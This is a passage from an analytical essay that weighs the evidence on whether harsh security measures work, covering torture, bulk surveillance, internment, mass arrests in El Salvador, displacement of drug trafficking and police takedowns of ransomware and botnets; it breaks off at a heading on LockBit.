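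The fullest public account is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The committee's staff spent more than three years reading over six million pages of CIA cables, emails and other records. They did not interview CIA officials, because a criminal investigation into destroyed interrogation videotapes had put many of them in legal jeopardy. Instead, the staff used interviews by the CIA's inspector general and historians. In their dissent, *Minority Views*, Republican senators Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014) treat the missing interviews as a serious flaw.

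To judge whether torture had worked, Senate Intelligence Committee staff examined 20 successes that the CIA had often credited to torture, such as foiled plots and captured terrorists. They used dated records to work out what the CIA had known beforehand and who had provided the information. The committee concluded that all 20 claims were wrong in some fundamental respect. In some cases, the tortured prisoner had contributed nothing. In others, the CIA already had the information or got it from someone else.

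The best-known dispute concerns Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaida member captured in Iraq in 2004, who helped the CIA identify Osama bin Laden's courier. The committee found that Ghul gave his most accurate information before the CIA tortured him. The CIA (2013) replied that he had only speculated before then and was more specific afterwards. Both accounts could be true, and neither shows what he would have said a month later if interrogators had kept questioning him without torture.

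The CIA admitted making serious mistakes early on, but maintained that prisoners it had subjected to the techniques provided intelligence that saved lives. It took no position on whether other methods would have produced the same information, calling the answer unknowable. It also admitted that it had never properly analysed whether the techniques worked. In *CIA's Torture Report Response*, Zenko found this admission as disturbing as anything in the Senate study.

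The committee's evidence is strong on whether the CIA's own success stories were accurate, but weaker on whether torture ever helps. The CIA picked the prisoners it thought knew most and often used force soon after they arrived, so there is no similar group of prisoners to compare them with. But the CIA presumably defended the programme with its best cases, and these did not hold up well.

Torture also led to some very serious mistakes. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whom the CIA had handed over to Egypt, told his interrogators that Iraq had trained al-Qaida members to use chemical and biological weapons. The US government used this claim to argue for invading Iraq. Al-Libi later withdrew it and said he had made it up to stop the abuse.

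### Can torture ever produce reliable information?

Darius Rejali's history *Torture and Democracy* (2007) explains why such mistakes are likely. People vary widely in how they react to pain, and exhaustion and injury damage their memory. Interrogators are bad at telling truth from lies, and a police force that relies on torture tends to neglect ordinary detective work. Even the Gestapo, in Rejali's account, depended mainly on informers and public cooperation. He thinks torture is better suited to frightening people and extracting false confessions than to gathering information.

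Suppose the police torture 100 suspects, 10 of whom know where a gang hides its weapons. If 8 of those 10 tell the truth and 60 of the other 90 make up an address to stop the pain, the police have 68 addresses, 60 of them wrong. They can find the right ones only by searching them all or comparing them with other information.

The Spanish Inquisition did compare answers in this way. The political scientist Ron Hassner studied its records of the hunt for people who secretly practised Judaism. According to his abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020), witnesses who were tortured and witnesses who were not gave matching information about collaborators, places, events and religious practices. Hassner concludes that the information was often reliable, contrary to the common belief that torture produces only lies.

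He doesn't think this supports modern torture, though. The inquisitors worked slowly, kept careful records and distrusted what people said under torture. *Anatomy of torture* (Hassner, 2022) adds that they used torture to test information they already had, not to discover anything startling. A policeman looking for a bomb that will explode tonight can't work like that. The inquisitors were also willing to torture anyone they thought was holding something back, and a government that copied them would have to do the same. On his website *Intelligence and Interrogation*, Hassner writes that American torture since 2001 sometimes provided useful intelligence, but that the information was often modest or misleading.

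Matching answers from tortured and untortured witnesses are also weaker evidence than they look. Witnesses who had not been tortured knew they might be next, and inquisitors who already suspected a particular family could lead both groups towards the same names. The historian Soyer (2017) thinks the Inquisition's use of torture in Spain and Portugal offers far more evidence that torture is counterproductive than that it works.

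Even accurate information may not reduce violence. Sullivan (2014), in *The (in)effectiveness of torture for combating insurgency*, used monthly records from Guatemala's civil war between 1977 and 1994 to test whether torture reduced killings. He compared changes in killings in towns where government forces had tortured people with changes in similar towns where they had not. Killings by the government's side rose significantly after torture, while killings by insurgents showed no consistent change. Guatemala was a favourable place for torture to succeed because the torturers were, as Sullivan points out, highly skilled soldiers.

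Sullivan's data come from newspapers, human rights groups and interviews, which must have missed a lot of secret torture. If some of the comparison towns also had torture chambers, the study would underestimate any effect. It also measures only short-term changes. Still, if torture regularly helped armies break up insurgent networks, insurgents should have killed fewer people afterwards, and he found no reliable sign that they did.

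### Phone records and foreign targets

The NSA's telephone programme stored the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. When analysts suspected that a number was connected to terrorism, they could look up every number it had been in contact with, then those numbers' contacts, and then one step further. If each person calls 100 different people, three steps can reach a million.

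In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency with access to secret files, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The programme had helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab, but the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the phone companies. The board later reported that the narrower system that replaced it had cost $100 million and led to one significant investigation before the NSA closed it in 2019.

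In July 2014 the board took a much more favourable view of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under this law, a special court approves general procedures once a year. The agencies can then target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each, and make American companies hand over the targets' emails and other messages. The board found about 30 cases in which the government first learned of unknown terrorists or plots through this surveillance, and about 20 in which the surveillance helped an existing investigation. Most of these cases were entirely outside the United States.

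The two programmes broke different rules to different degrees. The telephone programme collected everyone's records in case some became useful. Section 702 relaxes the rules on approval, since no judge approves individual targets, but an analyst still needs a reason to choose each one. On the board's evidence, collecting the contents of fewer people's messages was more useful than collecting everyone's telephone records.

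In 2014 New America, a research institute in Washington, studied how the authorities had begun investigating 225 people accused in the United States of terrorism linked to or inspired by al-Qaida. Tips from families and communities had started about 18 per cent of these investigations, and informers 16 per cent. Section 702 accounted for 4.4 per cent and the telephone records for at most 1.8 per cent. These figures fit the evidence from Iraq and Italy on how much states depend on people who talk to them.

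But New America could not identify the source in about 28 per cent of cases, and secret surveillance could have been the source in some of those. Counting American defendants also leaves out most of what Section 702 is for. If the NSA reads a message in Yemen and the local police arrest the sender, the case does not reach an American court. The study is therefore better evidence against the telephone programme, which was supposed to find terrorists inside the United States, than against Section 702.

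### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but the surveillance continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court approvals already in force remain valid until they run out. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that favours tighter limits, dates the latest approval to 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027.

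After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The court could hardly review that many targets individually, so this rule would probably end most of the collection.

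Much of the argument in Congress is about a narrower rule. When a foreign target writes to an American, the NSA collects the American's side too, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. In February 2025 a federal court became the first to hold that such searches generally need one. The case then went to an appeals court for the second time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. Sledge (2026) reported in late November, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before a new Congress took office, while Senator Ron Wyden and others were holding out for major reforms such as a warrant requirement.

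The FBI has already cut these searches by 94 per cent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. That cut would be a good test of how much the searches were worth, but the cases that would show it are mostly secret. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the government instead cites Section 702's role in the president's daily intelligence briefing, more than 60 per cent of which it says relies on the power. Like a count of arrests, that figure measures how much officials use the power, not what would happen without it.

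### Internment in Northern Ireland

On 9 August 1971 the British Army arrested 342 people across Northern Ireland to intern them, or detain them without trial. The police lists were badly out of date, and the army had to release more than 100 of the detainees within two days. Everyone arrested that day came from the Catholic, nationalist side, although Protestant loyalists had been killing people too.

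In 1971, about 30 people died in the conflict before the arrests, roughly 4 a month, and about 140 died in the rest of the year, roughly 30 a month. Nearly 500 died in 1972, the deadliest year of the conflict. That January, on Bloody Sunday, soldiers shot dead 13 people at a march in Derry against internment, and young Catholics joined the Provisional IRA in large numbers.

Internment can't fully explain the rise in violence, because IRA bombings were already increasing before August, which is why the government introduced it. But the violence jumped within hours of the first arrests. A 2021 inquest found that ten people shot in one Belfast district over the first three days were entirely innocent. Britain detained 1,981 people before it ended internment in December 1975, and only 107 of them were loyalists.

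Ministers had expected better because internment seemed to have worked before. The IRA fought a small campaign along the border from 1956 to 1962, and both the Northern Irish and Irish governments interned its members. The IRA ended the campaign, complaining of a lack of public support. In 1971 the Irish Republic refused to intern anyone, so IRA members could escape across the border. The IRA also had far more sympathy in Catholic areas that had recently suffered loyalist attacks. Internment may therefore work tolerably well against a small, unpopular group whose members the police can name, but police with that much information may also be able to defeat the group by lawful means.

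### Military commissions and federal courts

A state that wants to convict suspects can instead create a court with easier rules. President George W. Bush set up military commissions for foreign terrorist suspects in November 2001, intending them to be quick and to protect secret evidence. The Supreme Court struck down the first version in 2006, partly because it violated Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions. Congress then had to write a new law.

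By the late 2010s the commissions had convicted eight people, and higher courts had completely overturned three of those convictions. A few guilty pleas have followed. Over about the same period, federal courts convicted more than 600 people on terrorism-related charges, according to the advocacy group Human Rights First. Many of those convictions were for lesser offences, such as lying to investigators, so the totals exaggerate the difference. But federal courts also handled serious cases. Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaida member charged in December 2001 over the September 11 attacks, was serving a life sentence by May 2006.

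Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the accused organiser of the 9/11 attacks, still hasn't stood trial. He was captured in 2003, moved to Guantánamo Bay in 2006 and charged in 2008 and again in 2011, according to the ABA Journal's *DC Circuit blocks accused 9/11 plotter's plea after US balks*. In 2024 he agreed to plead guilty in return for life imprisonment rather than a possible death sentence. Military prosecutors approved the deal, but Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin withdrew from it, and an appeals court threw it out in July 2025. The Supreme Court refused to revive it on 19 October 2026 (Whitehurst, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects effort to revive Khalid Sheikh Mohammed plea deal*).

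A military judge has set the trial for 5 June 2028, more than 25 years after Mohammed's capture. Prosecutors had asked for January 2027, but the judge thought this unrealistic, partly because the court still has to decide whether to exclude evidence from FBI interviews, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Accused 9/11 mastermind Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, 3 co-defendants set for 2028 trial*. The defendants gave those interviews after years in secret CIA prisons, and their lawyers argue that torture there tainted whatever they said later.

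A federal court would have faced the same difficulty. Ahmed Ghailani, accused of helping to bomb two American embassies in Africa in 1998, had also been in CIA custody. At his 2010 trial in New York, the judge excluded an important witness because the government had found him through Ghailani's coerced statements. The jury acquitted Ghailani on more than 280 charges and convicted him on one, for which he received a life sentence. So some of the delay at Guantánamo comes from the earlier torture and some from using a new kind of court, where lawyers have had to argue basic questions that federal courts settled long ago.

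### El Salvador's mass arrests

El Salvador is the best evidence that dropping rules of proof can work. Two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, controlled much of the country and lived by extortion. In late March 2022 gang members killed 87 people in three days. Parliament declared a state of emergency that suspended the right to a lawyer and let the police hold suspects for 15 days, instead of three, before bringing them before a judge. Police and soldiers arrested people because of tattoos, old police records or anonymous phone calls. By 2025 they had arrested more than 85,000 people, about one in 70 of the population.

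| Year | Official homicides |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 6,656 |
| 2019 | 2,398 |
| 2021 | 1,147 |
| 2022 | 495 |
| 2023 | 154 |
| 2024 | 114 |

The official figures leave out people killed in clashes with the police or army, deaths in prison and many of the bodies found in unmarked graves. Even if the true number for 2024 were three times the official one, it would still be 70 per cent lower than in 2021.

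The earlier decline is a better objection, since homicides had already fallen by 83 per cent before the emergency began. Had they kept falling at the same average rate, about 25 per cent a year, there would have been roughly 480 in 2024. The crackdown would then account for the difference between 480 and the actual 114, not for the whole fall since 2015. But this may understate its effect. The US Treasury said in 2021 that President Nayib Bukele's officials had given gang leaders money and privileges to keep killings down, which the government denies. If so, the gangs could raise the number again whenever they liked, as they seem to have done in March 2022, until the arrests took away their ability to do so.

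El Salvador had tried mass arrests before, in a crackdown that began in 2003 and was called *mano dura*, or "firm hand". Police arrested thousands of young men, but judges released most of them for lack of evidence. Homicides rose, and the gangs became better organised in prison. Courts that insisted on proof do seem to have prevented that crackdown from removing the gangs from the streets. However, the suspension of legal rights was not the only change in 2022, because the state also had more soldiers to send and soon built a vast new prison.

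The gangs were unusually easy targets. Many members had tattoos showing which gang they belonged to, and they lived in the neighbourhoods they controlled, where residents knew them. They were also poor and lightly armed by the standards of Latin American organised crime. In 2016, *The New York Times* and the Salvadoran news site El Faro estimated that MS-13 took in $31.2 million a year, or about $15 a week for each member. The gangs could terrorise bus drivers and shopkeepers, but they didn't have the weapons to fight an army or the money to bribe a whole government.

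Ecuador's gangs are richer than El Salvador's, export cocaine and have allies abroad. Its president declared an "internal armed conflict" in January 2024 and sent soldiers into the streets and prisons. Killings fell that year, then reached a record in the first half of 2025. This suggests that emergency powers and soldiers are not enough by themselves, though it is not a fair test of the Salvadoran method because Ecuador arrested a much smaller share of its population.

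Thousands of innocent Salvadorans went to prison. Earlier estimates put gang membership at 60,000 to 70,000, so even if the police caught every member, at least 15,000 of the people they arrested did not belong to a gang, though some may have worked with one. Bukele said in late 2024 that the state had released 8,000 innocent people. Cristosal, a Salvadoran human rights group, had documented at least 261 deaths in custody by mid-2024. Some of those prisoners died of illness, but the average of about 115 deaths a year is close to the official number of homicides in 2024.

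Bukele lost little support over any of this. He won re-election in February 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote, because most Salvadorans could walk through their own neighbourhoods safely for the first time in years. People may accept very broad repression if it quickly makes them safer and they don't expect to be arrested themselves, but internment in Northern Ireland met neither condition for Catholics.

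The loss of legal protection also affects people who have nothing to do with gangs. In May 2025 the police arrested Ruth López, who led Cristosal's anti-corruption work, on charges of illicit enrichment. Two months later Cristosal moved its staff out of the country.

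## Does enforcement shrink illicit networks or only move them?

El Salvador arrested gang members faster than the gangs could recruit new ones. Few police forces can do that with a drug trade. When they arrest a dealer, another may take over the corner, and when they watch the corner, the dealer may move to the next street. Both are examples of *displacement*, the movement of crime to another place, time, method or group in response to enforcement.

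*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, lists five forms of displacement. A burglar who notices more patrols might try another street, wait until the patrol has gone, choose houses without alarms, find a quieter way in, or take up shoplifting. Guerette puts newcomers who take over from arrested offenders in a separate category, replacement, but someone trying to shrink a drug trade has to worry about both displacement and replacement.

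Enforcement still reduces crime if only some of it moves elsewhere. If 100 crimes disappear from one street and 50 appear on the next, there are 50 fewer crimes. Crime can also fall in nearby areas where the police did nothing, which criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*. This may happen because burglars, for example, don't know where the patrols end. Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, which had checked for these effects 572 times. They found displacement in 26 per cent of the checks and diffusion in 27 per cent.

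### Removal and replacement

A network shrinks only if it loses members faster than it replaces them:

members next month = members this month − removals + replacements

In a hypothetical city with 100 drug dealers, the police arrest 6 a month and 6 newcomers replace them, so the total stays at 100. If the police raise arrests to 10 a month and replacement stays at 6, the network loses 4 dealers a month and is gone in 25 months.

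But a shortage of dealers may make dealing more profitable. Suppose one extra person joins each month for every ten dealers missing. Once 40 are missing, four extra recruits bring the number joining each month to 10, and the network stops shrinking at 60 dealers.

| Months after arrests rise | Dealers, fixed replacement | Dealers, rising replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 76 | 81 |
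| 12 | 52 | 71 |
| 25 | 0 | 63 |

The police make 250 arrests in both cases, so their arrest figures would look equally impressive. To wipe out the second network, they would have to arrest more than 16 dealers a month until none were left. If they went back to 6 a month before then, the network would grow back to 100.

Whether removals raise traffickers' profits depends on how much buyers cut back when the price rises. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, cites an estimate that a 10 per cent rise in the price of cocaine reduces purchases by about 5 per cent. If the police cut supply by 10 per cent, the price would rise by about 20 per cent and traffickers' revenue by roughly 8 per cent. Castillo and Kronick (2020), in *The Logic of Violence in Drug War*, show that seizures can increase profits even when revenue falls slightly, because traffickers also spend less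 on buying drugs.

### Patrolling hot spots

Displacement is often small when police concentrate on *hot spots*, the few street corners, shops and blocks where much of a city's crime happens. Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, combined 60 tests of extra police attention at such places. Their results imply a reduction in crime of about 14 per cent compared with similar places that had ordinary policing, and about 11 per cent in randomised trials. The paper reports these reductions as 16 and 12 per cent, but its formula gives an overall ratio of 1.16, which means that crime at the untreated places was 16 per cent higher than at the treated ones.

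In 26 of the tests, researchers also measured crime in the surrounding streets. Crime there was about 6 per cent lower than around the untreated hot spots, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 per cent lower to about 1 per cent higher. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), an earlier review with 40 such tests, found a small but statistically significant reduction in nearby crime. Only one test, of foot patrols in Philadelphia, found statistically significant displacement, and those patrols still prevented more violence than they displaced.

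But most of these tests looked for displaced crime only a block or two away. Braga and colleagues acknowledge that it may scatter too widely to be noticed. Suppose a hot spot has 100 crimes a year and the district around it has 1,000. If patrols prevent 14 crimes at the hot spot, a rise of 1.4 per cent in the rest of the district would cancel the gain, and few studies could detect that.

A much larger experiment in Bogotá was better able to detect displacement. In 2016 the city randomly chose 756 streets for doubled police patrol time and 201 for better lighting and cleaning, and left others as they were. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the two measures together prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets over eight months. But across the city, reported crime rose by about 800, or 2 per cent. Although that rise could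 be due to chance, the published version of the study (2021) rules out a total reduction of more than 2 per cent.

The Bogotá estimates are about 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent ones. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is. A possible explanation is that a thief can steal a phone on another street, whereas a man prevented from starting a fight may calm down. *More than meets the eye* (2025) fits this explanation, because it found that violent crime fell across a whole Texas city after hot-spot policing began there, compared with two other Texas cities, though something else could have changed there too.

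### Coca and cocaine

Drug trafficking is more like phone theft than like a fight, because the motive lasts and there are many places to do it. When Bolivia and Peru destroyed coca crops in the 1990s, farmers in Colombia planted more. Colombia destroyed large areas of coca in the 2000s, and cultivation recovered in Peru and Bolivia. According to research cited by Dell, the total area stayed about the same. By 2023 Colombia was growing more coca than ever, about 253,000 hectares by the United Nations' estimate.

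Eradication may still have had some effect despite these shifts, because demand was also changing and total cultivation might have grown without it. The United States imprisoned 15 times as many people for drug offences in 2000 as in 1980, but Kuziemko and Levitt, whose work Dell cites, estimate that this raised cocaine prices by only 5 to 15 per cent, which would have reduced consumption by at most about 7.5 per cent.

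Smuggling routes moved as well. Cocaine used to reach the United States mainly through the Caribbean. When American authorities increased patrols there, traffickers sent more of it through Mexico.

### Mexico's war on traffickers

President Felipe Calderón sent the army against Mexico's cartels in December 2006, and many mayors from his National Action Party (PAN) helped the campaign locally. Governments tend to crack down where they expect trouble. To avoid this selection effect, Dell compared towns where a PAN candidate narrowly won the mayoralty between 2007 and 2010 with towns where one narrowly lost. The two groups had been similar beforehand, including in their levels of violence.

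Towns with a new PAN mayor had 27 to 33 more drug-related murders a year per 100,000 people. Such murders became 5.5 times as common where the PAN narrowly won, and doubled where it narrowly lost. More than 85 per cent of drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing each other. The increase was concentrated in the towns that traffickers probably valued most, which suggests that rivals tried to take over after crackdowns weakened the local gang.

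Dell also predicted where the drugs would go. She treated Mexico's roads as a network and calculated the cheapest route from each drug-producing area to the American border, avoiding towns where a PAN mayor had narrowly won. When a new predicted route ran through a town, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18 per cent, and the chance of a drug-related murder in a given month rose from 4.8 to 6.2 per cent. She hadn't used seizures to make the predictions, so the rise in seizures is good evidence that traffickers changed their routes. But she could not tell what share of the drugs moved to other routes and what share never reached the United States.

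Enforcement in Colombia may have made the fighting in Mexico worse. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo found in *Scarcity without Leviathan* that more people were murdered in Mexico in months when Colombia seized more cocaine, particularly near the American border and in towns with at least two rival cartels. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the study, the shortage of Colombian cocaine accounts for about 10 to 14 per cent of the rise in Mexico's murder rate between 2006 and 2009.

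They think scarcity made the trade more profitable, and so more worth fighting over. The annual figures do not clearly support this. Colombia's supply fell from about 520 tonnes to 200, while the American street price rose from about $135 to $185 a gram. Selling 38 per cent as much cocaine at 137 per cent of the price would roughly halve revenue. The comparison is crude, because American dealers also sold cocaine from Peru and Bolivia, and much Colombian cocaine went elsewhere. The monthly link between seizures and murders is better evidence, though it doesn't directly measure profits.

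Castillo and Kronick turn the fighting into a mathematical model. A cartel's share of the smuggling routes is

g / (g + G)

where *g* is what it spends on gunmen and weapons and *G* is what all its rivals spend. The cartel earns the same share of the trade's total profits, minus *g*. If *n* equal cartels care only about the present, this implies that together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the profits on fighting, which is half with two cartels and three-quarters with four. Larger profits then mean more violence.

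Cartels that expect to last for years can avoid much of the fighting over routes by sharing them and punishing anyone who cheats. A boss who expects to be dead or in prison soon has less reason to keep such an agreement, so killing or capturing bosses makes war more likely. Castillo and Kronick argue that the state can reduce both supply and violence only by concentrating on whichever cartel breaks the peace. If it punishes every cartel whenever violence rises, it may cause more fighting. However, their model keeps the number of cartels fixed, and changes in that number were a major part of what happened in Mexico.

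### Removing the bosses

Mexico had six major trafficking organisations in December 2006. The army and police then killed or captured many of their leaders. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Gabriela Calderón and colleagues, 2015) compared places where this happened with similar places where it did not. Drug-related murders rose, mostly within six months. Murders among the rest of the population also rose, and for longer, perhaps because gunmen without a boss turned to robbery and extortion. Removing a lieutenant increased violence mainly in towns on trafficking routes.

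These results are consistent with the finding that terrorist groups may end sooner after losing a leader. A cartel can fall apart while its trade continues, because its former members still know the suppliers and the roads. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel, for example, emerged around 2010 from the remains of an organisation that arrests had broken up, and became one of Mexico's most powerful cartels. By 2020 the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, counted about 200 armed criminal groups in the country.

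*Displacement and disconnection* (2026) reports that the crackdown also pushed criminal groups into other businesses, such as large-scale fuel theft, and contributed to more than 300,000 murders. The crackdown did not cause all of these murders, since Mexico had nearly 8,700 in 2007. But the annual number passed 25,000 in 2010 and 36,000 in 2018, so the strategy failed to make the country safer.

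More recent cases fit the same pattern. In July 2024 American agents arrested Ismael Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa cartel, after a son of his former partner tricked him onto a plane to the United States. The two men's factions went to war that September and killed well over a thousand people. In February 2026 the Mexican army killed Nemesio Oseguera, the head of the Jalisco cartel, and his followers blocked roads and burned vehicles across much of the country.

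Officials reported that Mexico's daily murder count fell by about 40 per cent between September 2024 and December 2025, a period of many arrests. Critics reply that disappearances rose and that some of the missing are probably dead. If the fall is real, removing criminals does not always increase violence nationally, even when it starts a war in one state.

### Closing online drug markets

Researchers can follow displacement almost daily on *darknet markets*, websites reached through software that hides the locations of users and servers. Buyers pay in cryptocurrency, and sellers mail the drugs. The sites publish their listings and customer reviews, so researchers who repeatedly copy the pages can see sellers leave one market and appear on another.

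In October 2013 the FBI closed Silk Road, the first large darknet drug market. Silk Road 2.0 opened about a month later. In November 2014 American and European police closed it, along with many smaller sites, in Operation Onymous. They missed two of the largest markets, Agora and Evolution, and many sellers moved there. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni found that many others stopped selling, but that the trade recovered within a couple of months. They also found that prices did not rise, so new sellers evidently didn't need higher prices to join.

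In Operation Bayonet, in 2017, police took advantage of displacement. Dutch police arrested the administrators of a market called Hansa in June and secretly ran it. In early July the FBI and its partners closed AlphaBay, the largest market. Its users didn't know why it had disappeared, and thousands of them moved to Hansa, where the police were recording passwords, messages and delivery addresses. The police closed Hansa on 20 July, after running it for 27 days, and announced what they had done.

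| | Operation Onymous, 2014 | Operation Bayonet, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Main markets closed | Silk Road 2.0 and smaller sites | AlphaBay and Hansa |
| Where users went | Agora and Evolution | Hansa at first, then Dream Market and others |
| What the police gained | Servers, money and 17 arrests | Control of a market, and about 10,000 buyers' addresses |
| Effect on sellers | Many moved or retired | Many also changed their names and security keys |

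Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh followed sellers to Dream Market, the largest surviving market. They found that Hansa sellers were more likely than AlphaBay sellers to start again under new identities. Sellers who change names lose years of good reviews, so Bayonet did more damage than an ordinary closure, but it did not end the trade. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, estimated that darknet market revenue dipped after 2017 and reached a new high by 2019.

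The operation also raised a moral problem, because about 27,000 transactions took place on Hansa while the police were running it. They did ban sales of fentanyl, an opioid that kills in tiny doses. Police who handle informers inside a gang face a similar choice about which crimes to allow.

### What is hard to replace

Some networks depend on skills that few people have. In November 2000 American agents arrested William Pickard and Clyde Apperson, who were making LSD with equipment they had kept in a former missile silo in Kansas. LSD is difficult to make, and its ingredients are hard to buy. In a national survey, the share of American high school seniors who had used it in the previous year fell from 6.6 per cent in 2001 to 1.9 per cent in 2003. Use had already been declining since the mid-1990s, so the arrests may not explain the whole fall. But no comparable drop followed arrests of street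 dealers, whose work takes little training.

Trust also takes time to rebuild. A cocaine buyer cannot sue a supplier who cheats him, so he prefers one he has dealt with before. Closing a market leaves those relationships intact if both sides can find each other elsewhere. The police ran Hansa in secret, which gave traders a reason to doubt every other market. Market administrators can do similar damage. In March 2015 the administrators of Evolution, which had gained from Operation Onymous, disappeared with about $12 million of their users' money.

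Fixed assets, such as a port or a border crossing, are harder to move than people, but this helps the police only if they can destroy or hold the asset. If they arrest the gang that controls a valuable road and then leave, rivals can still fight over the road. Coca fields pose the opposite problem, because farmers can replant them in another valley or country. El Salvador's government kept soldiers and police in the gangs' old neighbourhoods after the arrests, so no rival could easily take over the extortion there.

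## Can police stop ransomware gangs and botnets they cannot reach?

El Salvador could keep soldiers in a gang's old neighbourhood because it was on the country's own territory. Many of the people who extort money from American hospitals and German factories live in Russia, where American and German police can't arrest them. But their victims, many of their servers and some of their money are outside Russia, so police have attacked the business there instead.

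### How the business works

*Ransomware* is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a secret key, which the criminals offer to sell. Most gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them on a "leak site", which puts pressure even on victims who have good backups.

The people who write ransomware usually don't use it themselves. Developers maintain the software, the leak site and the payment system. *Affiliates* break into companies, install the ransomware and keep most of the ransom. LockBit, for several years the biggest of these operations, let its affiliates keep about 80 per cent. Affiliates can switch developers whenever they like, so developers compete for them. ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* mentions that a group called Qilin offered its affiliates in-house legal services in 2025.

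A *botnet* is a network of computers that a criminal controls without their owners' knowledge. Its operator can use it to send spam, flood a website with traffic or install other criminals' software for a fee. Many ransomware attacks start from a computer that someone else had already infected. The Dutch police announcement *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026) describes how this worked with a program called Gootloader. The criminals infected ordinary websites and pushed them up the search results. People who clicked on those sites could get Gootloader on their computers, and later ransomware.

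### Why arrests are rare

Russia's constitution forbids the government to extradite its citizens. The Russian authorities have mostly left ransomware gangs alone as long as the gangs don't attack Russian targets, and some ransomware shuts itself down if it finds a Russian keyboard setting. This makes Russia a sanctuary for the gangs, much as Pakistan was for the Taliban, except that the hackers never have to cross the border to attack.

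Russia has occasionally acted against ransomware gangs. In January 2022, after months of American pressure, it arrested 14 alleged members of the ransomware gang REvil. It did not hand them over, and cooperation collapsed when it invaded Ukraine the following month.

Foreign police therefore wait for suspects to travel, or look for gang members who live in other countries. Israel arrested an alleged LockBit developer, Rostislav Panev, in August 2024 and extradited him to the United States the next year. In November 2026, news outlets reported Italy's extradition of a Kazakh ransomware suspect. Such arrests can remove a skilled person, but they depend on a suspect's mistake or bad luck.

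### Working from a distance

Police can seize a gang's servers even when they cannot reach the people who rent them, because hosting companies in cooperative countries obey court orders. The gang then has to rebuild on new servers, which may take only days if it has kept full backups.

Infected computers regularly contact their controller for orders. In *sinkholing*, police or security companies redirect those messages to a server of their own. This stops the criminals from giving orders and shows which machines are infected. Sinkholing is harder when the computers pass orders to each other instead of using a central server. Sality, an old botnet of this kind, gave its operator access to as many as a million machines at its peak. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that American authorities and their partners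 sinkholed it on 31 August 2026.

If investigators secretly get inside a gang's systems, they may also find its decryption keys. Victims given these keys can unlock their files without paying the ransom, but the gang can still publish the data it stole.

Sanctions can reduce a gang's income without an arrest. If the United States puts a developer on its sanctions list, an American company that pays his gang may be breaking the law, so victims have a reason to refuse. Publishing his name also makes it risky for him to travel or keep money abroad, and his colleagues may wonder what else the police know.

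### Emotet and Hive

Emotet was a botnet that sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers and redirected the infected machines. German police then sent the machines an update that deleted Emotet in April. But its leaders were still free, and in November, almost ten months after the takedown, they began rebuilding it on computers that an allied botnet, TrickBot, already controlled. By early 2022 Emotet was again among the most common malicious programs in the world.

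The FBI got into the network of Hive, a ransomware group, in July 2022 and stayed hidden for about six months. During that time it gave decryption keys to more than 300 organisations that Hive was attacking, and it later gave more than 1,000 to earlier victims. In January 2023 American, German and Dutch authorities seized Hive's servers, and the group never returned under its own name.

The FBI said this had saved victims $130 million in ransoms, but that is the amount Hive had demanded, and some victims would have refused to pay or negotiated a lower ransom. Still, the keys helped victims whether or not the takedown lasted. The operation also revealed that only about a fifth of Hive's victims had reported the attack to the authorities.

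Nine months after the seizure, a new group called Hunters International appeared with much of Hive's code, which it said it had bought. The group lasted until 2025.

Takedowns can also make criminals more dangerous for a while. In December 2023 the FBI disrupted the ransomware group ALPHV and offered decryption keys to more than 500 victims. ALPHV's administrator responded by telling affiliates they could now attack hospitals. In February 2024 an affiliate hit Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical payments, and the company's owner paid a $22 million ransom. ALPHV's leaders kept the affiliate's share and disappeared.

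### LockBit and Operation Cronos

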